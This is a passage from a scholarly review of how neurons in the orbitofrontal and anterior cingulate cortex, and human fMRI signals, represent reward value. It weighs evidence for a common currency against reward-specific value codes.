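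Their own method groups the responses before it considers any variable. Suppose that across the three rows of the table above, one neuron fires 10, 15 and 20 times a second and another fires 2, 3 and 4 times. If one subtracts each neuron's average and scales the results to the same length, both neurons end up at

(−0.71, 0, 0.71),

because their firing has the same pattern. Each response thus becomes a point on the surface of a sphere. With three combinations of offers and choice the sphere is an ordinary one; the real data had nine or ten combinations and needed as many dimensions. One algorithm then looks for clusters of points. Another assigns each point to the nearest variable from some chosen set, and the researchers search for the set of variables whose grouping agrees best with the clusters.

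Onken and colleagues applied the method to 2,047 responses from 1,008 neurons in two monkeys. They found distinct classes, which again matched the offer values, the chosen value and the chosen juice. This is better evidence for separate types than the original sorting, because the choice of variables could affect only what the classes were called, not whether they existed.

Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded single OFC neurons while monkeys weighed costs against benefits, then analysed the population as a whole. They looked for "dimensions", which are weighted sums of the firing of many neurons, and found separate ones for value and for choice. This result could come from distinct types of neuron or from neurons that each respond to a mixture of value and choice. In a mixed population, a signal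 about one reward's value could exist only in the combined firing of many cells, so looking for it cell by cell would make little sense.

### What a value is attached to

A juice's value depends on more than its flavour and amount. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which OFC neurons combined other attributes. Roesch and Olson found that the amount of juice and the delay before it arrived had opposite effects on firing in the monkey OFC, as expected of a value signal. Wallis and colleagues found that amount, probability and physical effort affected firing. When Watson and Platt's macaques gave up juice to look at pictures, the firing of OFC neurons tracked the combined value inferred from the monkeys' choices. In rodents, by contrast, separate groups of cells encoded the amount of food and the delay.

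Combining attributes in this way does not require a common currency between rewards. A neuron that discounts the value of grape juice for the delay still tracks the value of grape juice.

Cai and Padoa-Schioppa also varied how far the monkey had to move its eyes to get each juice. Offers appeared as crosses or diamonds instead of squares. Crosses meant that getting the juice would take a short eye movement, and diamonds meant a long one. The offers disappeared after a second, and the two targets appeared a second later. Until the targets appeared, the monkey knew how far it would have to move its eyes for each juice but not in which direction. The monkeys disliked the long movements only slightly. Making a short movement instead of a long one was typically worth 0.17 units of juice B to one monkey and 0.33 to the other.

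Neurons reflected the monkeys' choice before the targets appeared, so the monkeys had chosen a juice before they could plan the movement. Some offer value neurons combined the kind of juice, its amount and the cost of the movement. This combination is close to the net value that Rolls said in 2019 had yet to be discovered, though the cost was small and the rewards were all juices.

As in the earlier experiments, Cai and Padoa-Schioppa found some neurons that followed the value of one juice, regardless of the effort needed to get it. They also found a type that the earlier experiments could not have revealed, which followed the value of the high-effort offer, whichever juice it contained. Such a neuron responds to one drop of A when A requires the long movement and to three drops of B when B does, and it fires equally if the two offers are equally valuable. It is not a common-currency neuron,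 because it does not respond to the low-effort offer, but it is not reward-specific either, because its firing does not depend on which juice is offered.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, offered mice pairs of juices and found the same three groups of cells as in monkeys, except that the values belonged to locations rather than juices. The brain area they recorded therefore represents the value on the left and the value on the right. Neurons in monkeys may also encode location when only location distinguishes the options. In one such task, Tsujimoto and colleagues found OFC neurons that responded according to which target the monkey had selected. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret this as a signal for the identity of the chosen target, which in that task was a location.

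The labels on OFC values therefore seem to vary with the task and the species. This makes offer value neurons weaker evidence that the brain keeps rewards separate, because keeping two offers apart requires less than keeping two rewards apart. Still, the monkeys' neurons in the original task labeled values by juice, even though location would have worked equally well.

### Offers that contain two juices

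In most of these experiments each offer contained a single juice, so the value of the offer and the value of the juice were the same. The bundle experiment by Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz separated the two. One monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant and a bundle of 0.3 ml each of blackcurrant and grape. A neuron that encoded the amount of blackcurrant or the total volume (0.8 ml against 0.6 ml) should fire more for the first option, and one that encoded the amount of grape should fire more for the second. Only a neuron that encoded overall value should respond equally to both.

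A substantial fraction of the OFC neurons behaved in that last way. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes one that also responded more strongly to a bundle the monkey preferred, even when that bundle contained less of one of the juices. This comparison rules out a neuron that simply responds to more of a particular juice.

These neurons are good evidence that the OFC can combine the values of two rewards into one signal from which neither can be recovered. Choosing between bundles requires this step, since a monkey that compared only the blackcurrant in each offer, or only the grape, would choose badly. But the combined signal may still be specific to one of the two bundles, and it doesn't show that the brain also combines rewards when they are alternatives. The neurons in the same area that tracked one juice could provide the inputs to the combined signal.

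### Equal firing without equal value

The table near the start of this section gives the offer value neurons for A and B the same number when the offers are worth the same. Their actual firing often differs, because each neuron adapts to the range of values that its own juice takes. Padoa Schioppa compared 937 offer value responses from sessions in which the value of the juice ranged over 2, 3, 4, 6 or 10 units. The difference between the lowest and the highest firing was about the same in all of them. He summarises this as

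firing = baseline + span × (value ÷ range),

where the span is the most that the neuron adds to its baseline. An offer at the top of the range adds the full span whether it is worth 2 units or 10.

Adaptation makes small differences in value easier to detect. Suppose a neuron can raise its firing rate by at most 20 impulses a second. If it had to cover every value from 0 to 100, offers worth 3 and 4 would differ by only 0.2 impulses a second, and random variation in firing would hide the difference. If it covered only values from 0 to 10, the same offers would differ by 2 impulses a second.

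The drawback of this adaptation is that a change in the range of amounts offered could distort the monkey's choices. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) explain how in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*. Suppose one drop of juice A is worth 2.5 drops of juice B, and the monkey is offered up to two drops of A and up to five of B. One drop of A brings the neurons for A to half their firing range, and 2.5 drops of B do the same to the neurons for B. The experimenters then raise the maximum for B to ten drops. Once the neurons have adapted, it takes five drops of B to reach half the firing range. If the brain simply compared the firing of the two groups, the monkey would start to treat one drop of A as worth five drops of B, even though it liked both juices as much as before.

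Rustichini and colleagues tested for this in 220 sessions. Halfway through each session they doubled or halved the range of one juice. If the monkeys had compared uncorrected firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices should have differed twofold between the two halves. The average ratio of the two exchange rates was 1.006, so the change in range had almost no effect on preferences.

The proposed correction is to weight each group's firing by the range of its juice:

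D = K_A·r_A − K_B·r_B.

Here r_A and r_B are the firing rates of the two groups above baseline, as fractions of their span, and the monkey chooses A when D is greater than zero. K_A and K_B are the strengths of the connections from each group to the next stage of the circuit, and each is proportional to the range of its juice. In the example, measured in drops of B, two drops of A are worth 5 and ten drops of B are worth 10, so K_A is 5 and K_B is 10. One drop of A then contributes 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and five drops of B contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the monkey chooses B, the more valuable offer.

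Rustichini and colleagues proved that, for neurons whose firing varies linearly with value, adaptation with this sort of correction maximizes the expected value of the chosen offer. This expected value is higher when the monkey picks the worse offer by mistake less often.

A firing rate that rises in a straight line with offered value is not usually the best possible response. Many sensory neurons use most of their firing range for the stimuli that occur most often. In one session of 247 trials, juice A was offered as exactly one drop in 169 trials and as two or three drops in only 39. If a neuron worked like these sensory cells, its firing rate would have risen steeply between zero and one drop and then flattened out. On average, the 447 offer value responses did not show this tendency. Rustichini and colleagues calculate that the benefit of adaptation outweighs the drawback of staying linear,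 and suggest that a linear code may make it easier to choose transitively.

The correction is still a hypothesis about the strength of connections. The monkeys' steady preferences show that something prevents the bias only if the monkeys use these neurons to choose. Otherwise, there would be nothing to correct. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, found that the neurons adapted only partially, and in an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues full adaptation took at least 10 to 20 trials. The connection strengths would therefore have to match the neurons' actual sensitivity at each moment, not the range that the experimenter had set.

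Because of range adaptation, the raw firing of offer value neurons does not represent the values of the two juices on a common scale. If the correction works as proposed, the values share a scale only after each group's firing has passed through its weighted connections. Chosen value neurons also adapt, but each responds to both juices with the same sensitivity, so within a session, equal firing for the two juices means equal value.

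It also complicates Rolls's suggestion that different rewards have roughly equal maximum values. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that the span of an offer value neuron's firing does not depend on whether its juice is the preferred one. The preferred and less preferred juices therefore produce about the same maximum firing, and a circuit that treated equal firing as equal value would make bad choices. Rolls meant maxima that evolution has set across all of an animal's needs. These experiments did not measure those maxima, but equal peaks in firing would be poor evidence that they are equal.

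### Neurons that change juices

Xie and Padoa-Schioppa's *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions* examined how the neurons respond when both juices on offer are replaced. Monkeys chose between juices A and B in the first part of a session and between two new juices, C and D, in the second. The researchers recorded 718 neurons in these sessions and 387 in control sessions, where both parts used the same two juices.

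Most neurons kept their type but encoded a different juice in the second part. One neuron followed the offer value of kiwi punch in the first part and the offer value of apple juice in the second. Another switched from peach to cherry. A chosen juice neuron that had fired when the monkey chose lemon Kool-Aid later fired when it chose grape. Some neurons seemed to change type, but some also did so in the control sessions, where nothing had changed, which indicates that there are errors in the classification. The difference between the two kinds of session was not statistically significant.

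Most neurons that had followed the preferred juice in the first part also followed the preferred juice in the second, and most that had followed the less preferred juice continued to follow the less preferred one. Two neurons that had favoured the same choice therefore generally continued to do so.

Xie and Padoa-Schioppa then ran a version in which juice A appeared in both parts. The monkeys first chose between A and B, and preferred A. They then chose between A and a new juice, C, and preferred C. The neurons for A typically switched to C, and the neurons for B switched to A. Neurons tied to the taste of A would have continued to follow A. According to a press release carried by Neuroscience News, no neuron is permanently tied to grape juice or apple juice.

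This seems to contradict menu invariance, the idea that a neuron encoding juice A should keep encoding it whether the alternative is B or C. The results probably differ because the 2008 experiment mixed all its pairs together, so the set of juices never changed, whereas the later one replaced a juice for a whole block of trials. Neurons may keep their assignments while the set of juices stays the same and receive new ones when it changes.

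Within a block of trials, an offer value neuron still meets the definition of reward-specific value, because its firing changes with the value of only one juice. But its firing alone does not identify that juice, so another part of the brain would have to keep track of which juice the neuron currently represents. Reward-specific signals had seemed simpler than plain amounts because they would not need a link between a value and its reward. If the neurons switch to representing a different juice, that advantage largely disappears, and Rolls's movement systems would have to get the identity of the goal from the current assignment or from areas such as the taste cortex.

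Remapping also weakens the objection that reward-specific signals would require a separate population of value neurons for each reward. Two groups of neurons can represent the values of any pair of juices if the brain reassigns them when the juices on offer change.

The rule for reassignment is uncertain. In all of these sessions, the preferred juice came in a smaller range of amounts than the other, so the neurons may have been reassigned according to range rather than preference. The experiments also offered only two juices at a time, and Xie and Padoa-Schioppa leave to future work how neurons are assigned among three or more.

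## Neurons that track one reward, its satiety or one attribute of an offer

Most of the recordings Rolls relies on come from an older kind of experiment in which the monkey makes no choices. The experimenter puts a liquid in the monkey's mouth, counts a neuron's impulses, feeds the monkey one food until it refuses more, and then repeats the test. The liquid is the same both times, so a change in the neuron's response reflects a change in the monkey.

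### One food until the monkey refuses it

Rolls still illustrates the effect with an OFC neuron that he, Sienkiewicz and Yaxley recorded in 1989. The neuron responded to the tastes of both glucose and blackcurrant juice. The researchers fed the monkey a 20% glucose solution and scored its behaviour from +2 (acceptance) to −2 (rejection). According to Rolls's 2023 review, *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, the neuron's response to glucose fell gradually to zero as the glucose lost its reward value. Its response to blackcurrant juice fell only a little, and the monkey still found the juice rewarding.

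Rolls had first found reward-specific satiety in neurons of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control feeding. After the 1989 work, he and his colleagues also found it in OFC neurons that respond to the sight and smell of food (1996) and to the texture of fat, such as cream, in the mouth (1999). Rolls calls the 1989 neuron typical, but a single example gives little idea of how many OFC neurons behave the same way.

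The laboratory also tested areas that send input to the OFC, and *Reward-specific satiety and reward-specific motivation* (Rolls, Zhang and Feng, 2025) reviews the results. After the monkey had eaten its fill, neurons in the primary taste cortex still responded to the taste of the food, and neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, still responded to the sight of it. The visual neurons also kept their responses when the experimenters changed an image from a signal of reward to a signal of punishment, whereas OFC neurons could reverse theirs after a single trial. Rolls concludes that in primates the OFC is the first cortical area to represent value. He does not extend this to rodents, where some effects of satiety appear earlier in the sensory pathways.

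These experiments are good evidence that the OFC's response to a food depends on what the monkey has just eaten. They are less informative about choice. A score between +2 and −2 doesn't measure how much juice the monkey would give up for glucose, so when the response to glucose had fallen by half, no one could tell whether glucose was worth half as much juice as before. The monkey also tasted one liquid at a time, so it had no second liquid to compare it with.

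*Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, a review of work on animals and people, points out that a change in motivation could explain the drop in firing just as well as a change in value could. The continued response to blackcurrant juice rules out a general loss of motivation, but not a loss of motivation to get glucose in particular.

A neuron can also distinguish between rewards without following their value. In *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, one neuron responded differently to berry, orange and grape juice, but its firing did not match the monkey's order of preference. The monkeys saw a single target on 82% of trials and had a choice on the rest, which left too few choice trials to relate the neurons' firing to the choices.

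### Satiety measured during choice

Satiety is hard to measure through choices because a monkey that is tired of grape juice may take the alternative every time, and an exchange rate can only be measured when the monkey is indifferent between two options. In a 2021 experiment, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues solved this by offering bundles of two juices. As one juice lost value, they could restore indifference by adding more of the other.

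At the start of one test, 0.3 ml of grape made up for the loss of 0.5 ml of blackcurrant, as it had in the earlier bundle experiment. As the monkey drank both juices over the session, the bundle with grape needed more and more blackcurrant to match blackcurrant alone. If it needed an extra 0.2 ml of blackcurrant, the 0.3 ml of grape would be worth only 0.3 ml of blackcurrant.

Two monkeys made 74,659 choices between bundles of this sort. Water and grape, strawberry, mango and apple juice all lost value relative to blackcurrant juice, while peach juice kept its value better than blackcurrant did. The method reveals only relative changes, since the exchange rate would have stayed the same if both juices had lost half their value. Licking provided a separate check. One monkey spent steadily less time licking in anticipation of grape juice, but its licking for blackcurrant hardly changed.

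When one bundle held only blackcurrant and the other only water, a monkey at first needed about three times as much water as blackcurrant to be indifferent between them, and later about six times as much. As a side effect of the design, it therefore ended up drinking more water, the liquid it had tired of.

The researchers tested 424 OFC neurons. Of these, 98 followed the value of the chosen bundle, and satiety changed the responses of 82 of those. One neuron at first fired more as the amount of either juice increased. After the monkey had drunk both for a while, the neuron's peak response to the largest amount of blackcurrant fell from 15.5 to 11 impulses a second, but it still responded more to that amount than to smaller ones. Its peak response to the largest amount of grape fell from 15.2 to 3.8, and it no longer distinguished between amounts of grape. The monkey's choices changed in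 the same way. Bundles that differed only in grape had been on separate indifference curves, but now lay on or near a single curve.

To compare firing with choice across many neurons, the researchers estimated how strongly a millilitre of each juice affected firing, and separately how strongly it affected choice. They plotted each pair of weights as an arrow whose angle is given by

tan(angle) = weight of blackcurrant ÷ weight of the other juice.

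At 45° the two juices count equally. When the monkey chose between a bundle and an empty alternative, the arrow for its choices turned from 40° before satiety to 65° during it. A millilitre of blackcurrant thus went from 0.84 to 2.1 times the weight of a millilitre of grape. The arrow for the neurons turned from 35° to 62°. It also became shorter, which Pastor-Bernier and colleagues attribute to general satiety, a loss of interest in all the rewards. When both bundles contained juice, the arrows turned less, from 40° to 52° for choices and from 38° to 45° for neurons.

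Individual neurons were less consistent. Some chosen value neurons fire more as value rises and others fire less, so a loss of value should lower firing in the first group and raise it in the second. When the alternative was empty, 46 of 86 neurons changed in the predicted direction and 35 in the opposite direction. When both bundles contained juice, only 25 of 70 changed as predicted, and 30 did the opposite. However, across 90 responses recorded with juice in both bundles, the exchange rate implied by a neuron's firing correlated at 0.60 with the rate implied by the monkey's choices. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how OFC neurons weigh one juice against another than about their overall level of firing.

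All 98 of these neurons responded to both juices. Another 61 neurons coded only one juice, but the researchers did not test them for satiety. They also could not test offer value neurons, because they had made the images of the two bundles too alike for the monkey to see as distinct objects. The satiety results therefore come from chosen value neurons, whose signal does not identify the reward. Satiety changes how much grape produces a given response, but does not make the response more specific to grape.

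The same applies to the neuron from 1989, which responded to both glucose and blackcurrant juice. Reward-specific satiety in a neuron shows that the brain distinguished the rewards before their values reached that neuron, but not that the neuron's own signal is specific to one reward.

### Synapses that weaken during a meal

In their 2025 model, Rolls and colleagues propose that OFC neurons respond less to a food as the monkey eats it because the terminals of the sensory neurons that food activates slowly run short of transmitter, the chemical that carries a neuron's signal to the next cell. Another food activates different sensory neurons, whose terminals still have enough. The group arrived at the synapses between sensory and OFC neurons by elimination. The OFC neurons themselves cannot be fatigued, because they still respond to other foods, and the taste and visual neurons that supply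 them cannot be responsible, because their firing does not fall.

Let x be the fraction of transmitter left in a terminal. It begins at 1, and the strength of the synapse is proportional to it. Averaged over individual impulses, the equation is

change in x per second = (1 − x)/τ − X·r·x,

where r is the number of impulses a second, X is the fraction of the remaining transmitter that each impulse uses, and τ is the time constant of recovery. To match the pace of satiety, the model needs a very small X of 0.0001 and a very long τ of 2,000 seconds. At 40 impulses a second, x then falls to about 0.26 after 400 seconds. At 10 impulses a second, it falls only to about 0.70. If the sensory neurons then went silent, the terminals would take about 23 minutes to regain half of what they had lost.

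In the simulation, 100 sensory neurons connect to ten value neurons. One food activates sensory neurons 1 to 10, and another activates neurons 11 to 20. The value neurons' firing slowly declines during the 400 seconds that the first food is present. It jumps back up when the second food replaces the first, then declines again.

A faster process produces the brief rise in value that follows a first taste. Each impulse makes a terminal temporarily more likely to release transmitter. The modellers let this process run for only the first five seconds, and firing was higher than usual for about six. The rise was brief largely because of this time limit. Without it, at a steady 40 impulses a second, the model's equation for this process would raise the probability of release within a few seconds and then keep it high for as long as the food was present.

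The model's main attraction is that it needs no separate system to track what the animal has eaten. It also accounts for why people find the smell of a food less pleasant after smelling it for about as long as a meal lasts, even if they eat nothing, because sensory activity alone would weaken the synapses. Satiety would also spread to similar foods, as is observed, because they share some of the same sensory neurons. The model does not address why an animal stops eating altogether, which depends on signals from the stomach and intestine.

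But Rolls and colleagues did not measure the weakening of the synapses. They inferred it by elimination, and they did not rule out that some other input to the OFC suppresses its response to the food just eaten. They also describe an effect that the model does not reproduce. After a monkey has eaten its fill of one food, a taste of another can partly restore the response to the first, until a little more of the first food abolishes it again. In the model the two foods have separate synapses, so tasting one cannot restore the response to the other.

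Cues that the animal does not see during the meal are a more serious difficulty. In an outcome devaluation test, a monkey eats its fill of one food and then chooses between objects it has learned to link with different foods. Monkeys normally start to avoid the object associated with the food they have just eaten. The neurons that respond to the sight of that object were not active during the meal, so their synapses should be at full strength. The object must lose its value by some other route, perhaps through a memory of the food's taste.

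The bundle experiment poses a related problem, because one juice lost more value than the other even though the monkeys saw a bar for each juice on every trial, so the visual inputs for the two were active about equally often. Different rates of depletion could explain this. Rolls and colleagues expect satiety to develop at different rates for different kinds of reward, such as food, water and social contact, but here the rates would have to differ between two juices, blackcurrant and grape.

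### Different foods, the same neurons

In the 2025 model, every food drives the same ten value neurons, so their firing represents the current food's value but not its identity. The model therefore has a common currency for foods, although it comes from the leading opponent of common-currency accounts.

It is also hard to reconcile with Rolls's account of decisions, in which an attractor network needs a separate input for each reward. If glucose and juice were both on offer, the ten value neurons would receive both inputs, and their firing would reflect some combination of the two. A decision network could not recover the separate values, 6 for glucose and 3 for juice, from that combined signal. Unless the monkey evaluates the foods one at a time, the OFC must also contain neurons that respond to some foods and not others.

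The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) contains reward-specific neurons. Rolls and colleagues note that some OFC neurons respond to any image that the monkey associates with a food reward, while others respond only to particular images, and only when those images signal reward. OFC neurons also vary in which tastes, textures and temperatures they respond to. Suppose one neuron fires ten times a second for either glucose or juice, and another fires ten times a second for glucose and twice for juice. The first neuron's firing rate is the same for both rewards, but the pair's joint response differs, at (10, 10) for glucose and (10, 2) for juice. The satiety model can therefore be right about the first neuron even if the population's activity identifies the reward.

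Enel, Wallis and Rich (2020), in *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex*, measured how much of each kind of information such a population contains. Two monkeys learned eight pictures, one for each of four levels of value in two types of reward. One type was juice at the end of the trial. The other was an increase in the length of an on-screen bar, which the monkey exchanged for juice every four trials. The researchers matched the two types in value, and the type of reward had little influence on the monkeys' choices.

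The recordings covered 798 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the OFC and 315 in the anterior cingulate cortex. The analysis used the trials that showed only one picture. At some point before the reward, value affected the firing of 73% of the OFC units, and reward type affected 30%. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the figures were 78% and 37%, although the higher figure for reward type came mostly from one monkey.

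These percentages understate how well the OFC distinguished the two types of reward. A computer program that read the whole OFC population identified the value correctly up to 93.5% of the time and the type up to 91.5%. The result for type is less far above chance, because guessing would be right half the time between two types but only a quarter of the time among four values. The program could identify the value until the reward arrived, but could identify the type only until around the time the monkey had to move a joystick.

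The OFC population thus encoded both value and reward type, and most of the value signal did not depend on the type. This is an easy test for a common currency, however, because a bar that can be exchanged for juice is much more like juice than warmth is like food. About 13% of units also responded nonlinearly to value, for example by firing only for one particular level. The usual search for neurons whose firing rises or falls steadily with value would miss these units.

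Neurons in the amygdala also distinguish between rewards. In *Temporally specific patterns of neural activity in interconnected corticolimbic structures*, Young, Spencer-Salmon and colleagues (2023) found that activity patterns in its basolateral part differed depending on which reward the animal expected. Grabenhorst and colleagues (2023, 2025), cited by Rolls and colleagues, recorded from the monkey amygdala and found some neurons that signal the value of whatever object the monkey is looking at and others that respond only to particular objects. The amygdala would be a useful place to test the synaptic model, since little is known about reward-specific satiety there.

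### Probability, amount and effort

Firing in the OFC varies with the amount of juice, its probability and the effort needed to get it, but the anterior cingulate cortex seems to do more to combine these attributes. Rolls's 2019 review, *The cingulate cortex and limbic systems for emotion, action, and memory*, concludes that neurons in the dorsal (upper) anterior cingulate are more likely than OFC neurons to reflect an action's cost and the probability of reward. Many neurons in both areas encode the value of the chosen option. But a group of anterior cingulate neurons, with no counterpart in the OFC, changes its firing with value in the same way whether the options differ in probability, amount or effort. These neurons also respond to the difference between the reward the monkey expected and the reward it received. OFC neurons instead tend to encode the value of a choice relative to the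 values of recent choices.

Averaging across neurons can hide value signals in both areas, because a rise in value makes some neurons fire more and others fire less. Of the 86 chosen value neurons that Pastor-Bernier and colleagues tested with an empty alternative, 55 fired more as value rose and 31 fired less. If the two groups were equal in number and strength, their average firing rate would not change with value.

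The anterior cingulate neurons are the best candidates for a common currency across attributes. But like OFC neurons that discount a juice for delay, they could still be specific to one reward. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary these attributes for two rewards and check whether the neuron responds equally to offers the monkey values equally.

Recordings made while monkeys chose between juices come closer to this test. *Neuronal encoding of subjective value in dorsal and ventral anterior cingulate cortex* reports that neurons in both banks of the cingulate sulcus, a groove in this region, encoded the value and identity of the chosen juice but not the values of the individual offers. Neurons in the dorsal bank were most active before the monkey moved, and their firing depended on the direction of the movement. Those in the ventral bank were most active after the juice arrived.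 Without a signal for each offer, this region is unlikely to be where the brain compares them, at least in this task, and its value signals look more like a result of the choice.

In Enel and colleagues' experiment, the computer program could read value from the OFC about 100 milliseconds earlier than from the anterior cingulate cortex, and reward type about 150 milliseconds earlier. This timing also fits the idea that the OFC passes the information on, though both areas could instead receive it from elsewhere at different speeds.

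A common currency for everything an animal cares about would have to include punishments as well as rewards, but many anterior cingulate neurons do not signal value on such a shared scale. Monosov (2017), in *Anterior cingulate is a source of valence-specific information about value and uncertainty*, recorded from monkeys as they learned to expect rewards or punishments. Many of the neurons were valence-specific, meaning that they signalled the value of expected rewards or of expected punishments, but not both. Others became more active for both. These neurons cannot be signalling overall value, which should rise with an expected reward and fall with an expected punishment. Monosov suggests that they may support vigilance, which is useful in either case.

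Much of the activity in the anterior cingulate cortex relates to actions. Rolls's 2019 review describes how Matsumoto and colleagues recorded from its dorsal part while monkeys looked at a cue before acting. About 25% of neurons reflected whether the monkey expected a reward, another 25% reflected whether it intended to move, and 11% reflected both. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, two macaques made choices that led to rewards through an intermediate step, which depended partly on chance. Anterior cingulate neurons encoded the combination of the choice, the intermediate step and the reward, which an animal needs to work out whether a reward came from a good choice or from luck.

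These results fit Rolls's proposal that the OFC represents what rewards are worth and the anterior cingulate cortex learns which actions obtain them. They also help explain why studies looking for a common currency get different results in the two areas. To decide whether an action is worth repeating, an animal needs to compare the action's benefits with its drawbacks, and the flavour of the juice matters less for that comparison.

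Flavour and probability may also be divided among other frontal areas. According to Stoll and Rudebeck (2024), in *Preferences reveal dissociable encoding across prefrontal-limbic circuits*, most current theories assume that the OFC combines an animal's taste preferences with all the other factors in a choice to compute the relative value of each option. They recorded from neurons in different areas of the macaque brain to examine how these represent which flavour is on offer and how likely it is to arrive. They found that the encoding is dissociable, meaning that the areas differ in what they represent. This counts against the idea that one region computes a single value from all the attributes and passes it to the others. Flavour and probability must still jointly influence the monkey's choice, but they could do so through several partial valuations that are combined only when it decides.

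## Human brain imaging of shared and reward-specific value

Nearly all recordings from monkeys compare one juice with another. Imaging studies in people can use food, money, pictures of faces or warmth on the hand, so they better test whether the brain values very different rewards in the same way, although they cannot measure single neurons.

Researchers have looked for shared or reward-specific signals in three ways. The first is to look for places where average activity rises with the value of several rewards. The second is to train a computer program to recognise the value of one kind of reward from the pattern of activity across many voxels, then test it on another kind. The third is to test whether activity drops when the same reward comes up twice in a row.

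### Overlapping activity

One voxel can contain separate neurons for food and for money, so a voxel's response to the value of both is only weak evidence that the same neurons respond to both. Researchers also usually blur their images to reduce noise, which mixes signals from neighbouring voxels and weakens the evidence further.

Overlap can still support a common scale if researchers compare the size of the responses as well as their location. Grabenhorst and colleagues did so in *A common neural scale for the subjective pleasantness of different primary rewards* (2010), the study Rolls cites for his claim that rewards share a scale. They looked for activity that followed the pleasantness of a taste in the mouth and of warmth on the hand. They found it in the ventral prefrontal cortex, both when they compared two separate groups of people and when the same people experienced both rewards.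 In the second case the same voxels followed both. For each reward the researchers fitted a line,

activity = intercept + slope × pleasantness,

and the two lines had very similar intercepts and slopes. If the intercepts had matched but the slope for warmth had been twice as steep, warmth rated 1 would have produced as much activity as a taste rated 2, and a mechanism that compared the raw signals would have favoured warmth.

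This is good evidence for a common scale, but it depends on ratings. Someone who gives a taste and a warm touch the same score may still prefer one of them, because people may rate tastes against other tastes and warmth against other touches. The result also does not show that the brain has a value signal that does not distinguish taste from warmth, since two separate sets of neurons could produce the same result if their activity changed with ratings at the same rate.

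Levy and Glimcher set a similar standard in 2012, based on preference instead of pleasantness. They wrote that evidence for a common currency requires equal activity whenever people find offers of two kinds of reward equally desirable. Only two of the studies they reviewed met this requirement, one comparing money with time spent looking at attractive faces and the other comparing money with food.

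For their meta-analysis, Levy and Glimcher took the voxel with the strongest value-related activity from each of 13 studies and marked it on a single brain template. The marks clustered in the vmPFC and the adjoining OFC, although the rewards varied widely. They concluded that a small region there tracks value in a common currency suitable for choosing between different kinds of reward.

The cluster of peaks shows that the strongest signals in different groups of people lie close together, but not whether the same neurons produce them. All 13 studies included money, so they provide little evidence about choices between other rewards, such as food and company. *The valuation system* (2013) pooled 206 fMRI studies of subjective value. The larger number of studies makes the location of value signals more certain, but pooled locations also can't show whether the same neurons produce the signals.

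Rolls relies on the same sort of evidence as Levy and Glimcher, although their conclusions sound opposed. That evidence bears on the common scale, which both sides accept.

Average activity also shows reward-specific satiety. Rolls describes an experiment in which people drank tomato juice until they were sated. Their OFC's response to tomato juice fell to zero, but its response to chocolate milk did not. The opposite happened after they drank chocolate milk until sated. As with the monkeys' neurons, this does not make the signal itself specific to one reward.

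### Training on one reward and testing on another

Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty designed a 2013 experiment to address the problem of overlap. They analysed scans of 13 people who had fasted for four hours. Participants saw 40 snacks, 40 sums of money and 40 "trinkets", such as books and DVDs, and bid between €0 and €4 for an 80% chance of getting each one.

At the end, the experimenters picked one trial from each category and drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and received the 80% chance; otherwise, they paid nothing and got nothing. The best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth to you. Someone who values it at €3 but bids €1 will miss it when the price is €2, and if they bid €4, they may have to pay €4.

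Average activity in part of the vmPFC rose with the bids for all three categories. The researchers removed this signal from the data, then trained a program to distinguish high-value from low-value items using the remaining pattern. Otherwise, the program could have relied on the average and treated rewards with different patterns alike. For example, suppose that valuable food raises activity by 3 in one voxel and by 1 in its neighbour, while valuable money raises it by 1 and 3. The average rise is 2 for both rewards. Subtracting it leaves (+1, −1) for food and (−1, +1) for money, so a program trained on food would mistake high-value money for low-value money and vice versa. A program trained on one reward can correctly classify the other only if the two leave similar patterns.

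In a medial prefrontal region above the orbital surface, training on one type of reward carried over to another in all six combinations, such as food to money and money to food. The effect was modest, and at the best location the weakest of the six tests had a t-score (the size of an effect relative to its uncertainty) of 2.40.

Lower down, in the medial OFC, the program could distinguish high from low value only within a category, for food towards the back of this area and for trinkets towards the front. No region had a value pattern specific to money, perhaps because money has no taste or smell, or because the screen showed how much each sum was worth. McNamee and colleagues found the same arrangement when they reanalysed an earlier experiment, which makes it less likely that the result arose by chance in their 13 participants.

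A bid of zero required no button press, so the program might have detected movement instead of value. When the researchers left out the zero bids, the shared pattern remained but was weaker, as expected with fewer trials. The pattern also appeared in the earlier experiment, where people had to respond on every trial.

A shared pattern across voxels is stronger evidence for a common currency than overlap, but separate populations of neurons could still produce it. If one voxel held 3,000 food neurons and 3,000 money neurons, and its neighbour held 1,000 of each, both rewards would produce the same pattern even though no neuron responded to both. McNamee and colleagues acknowledge that the resolution of fMRI limits their conclusion.

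The experiment also did not test whether the values shared a scale. The researchers split each category at its own median, so a €2 bid could count as high for a snack but low for a book. The program therefore learned to recognize higher-than-usual value within a category, which it could do even if the same brain activity corresponded to different amounts of money in different categories. And because every bid was in euros, the shared pattern might partly reflect the price the person had decided on.

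The evidence for category-specific values has a different weakness, because it depends on a negative result. McNamee and colleagues called a region category-dependent if the program worked within a category but not across categories. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a weak shared pattern.

### Value or importance

Most of these experiments used only rewards, and a more valuable reward also matters more to the person expecting it. A region might therefore respond to salience, which is how much something matters, whether good or bad, rather than to value. Punishments can distinguish the two because a severe electric shock has very low value but high salience. As a shock gets worse, a value signal should fall and a salience signal should rise.

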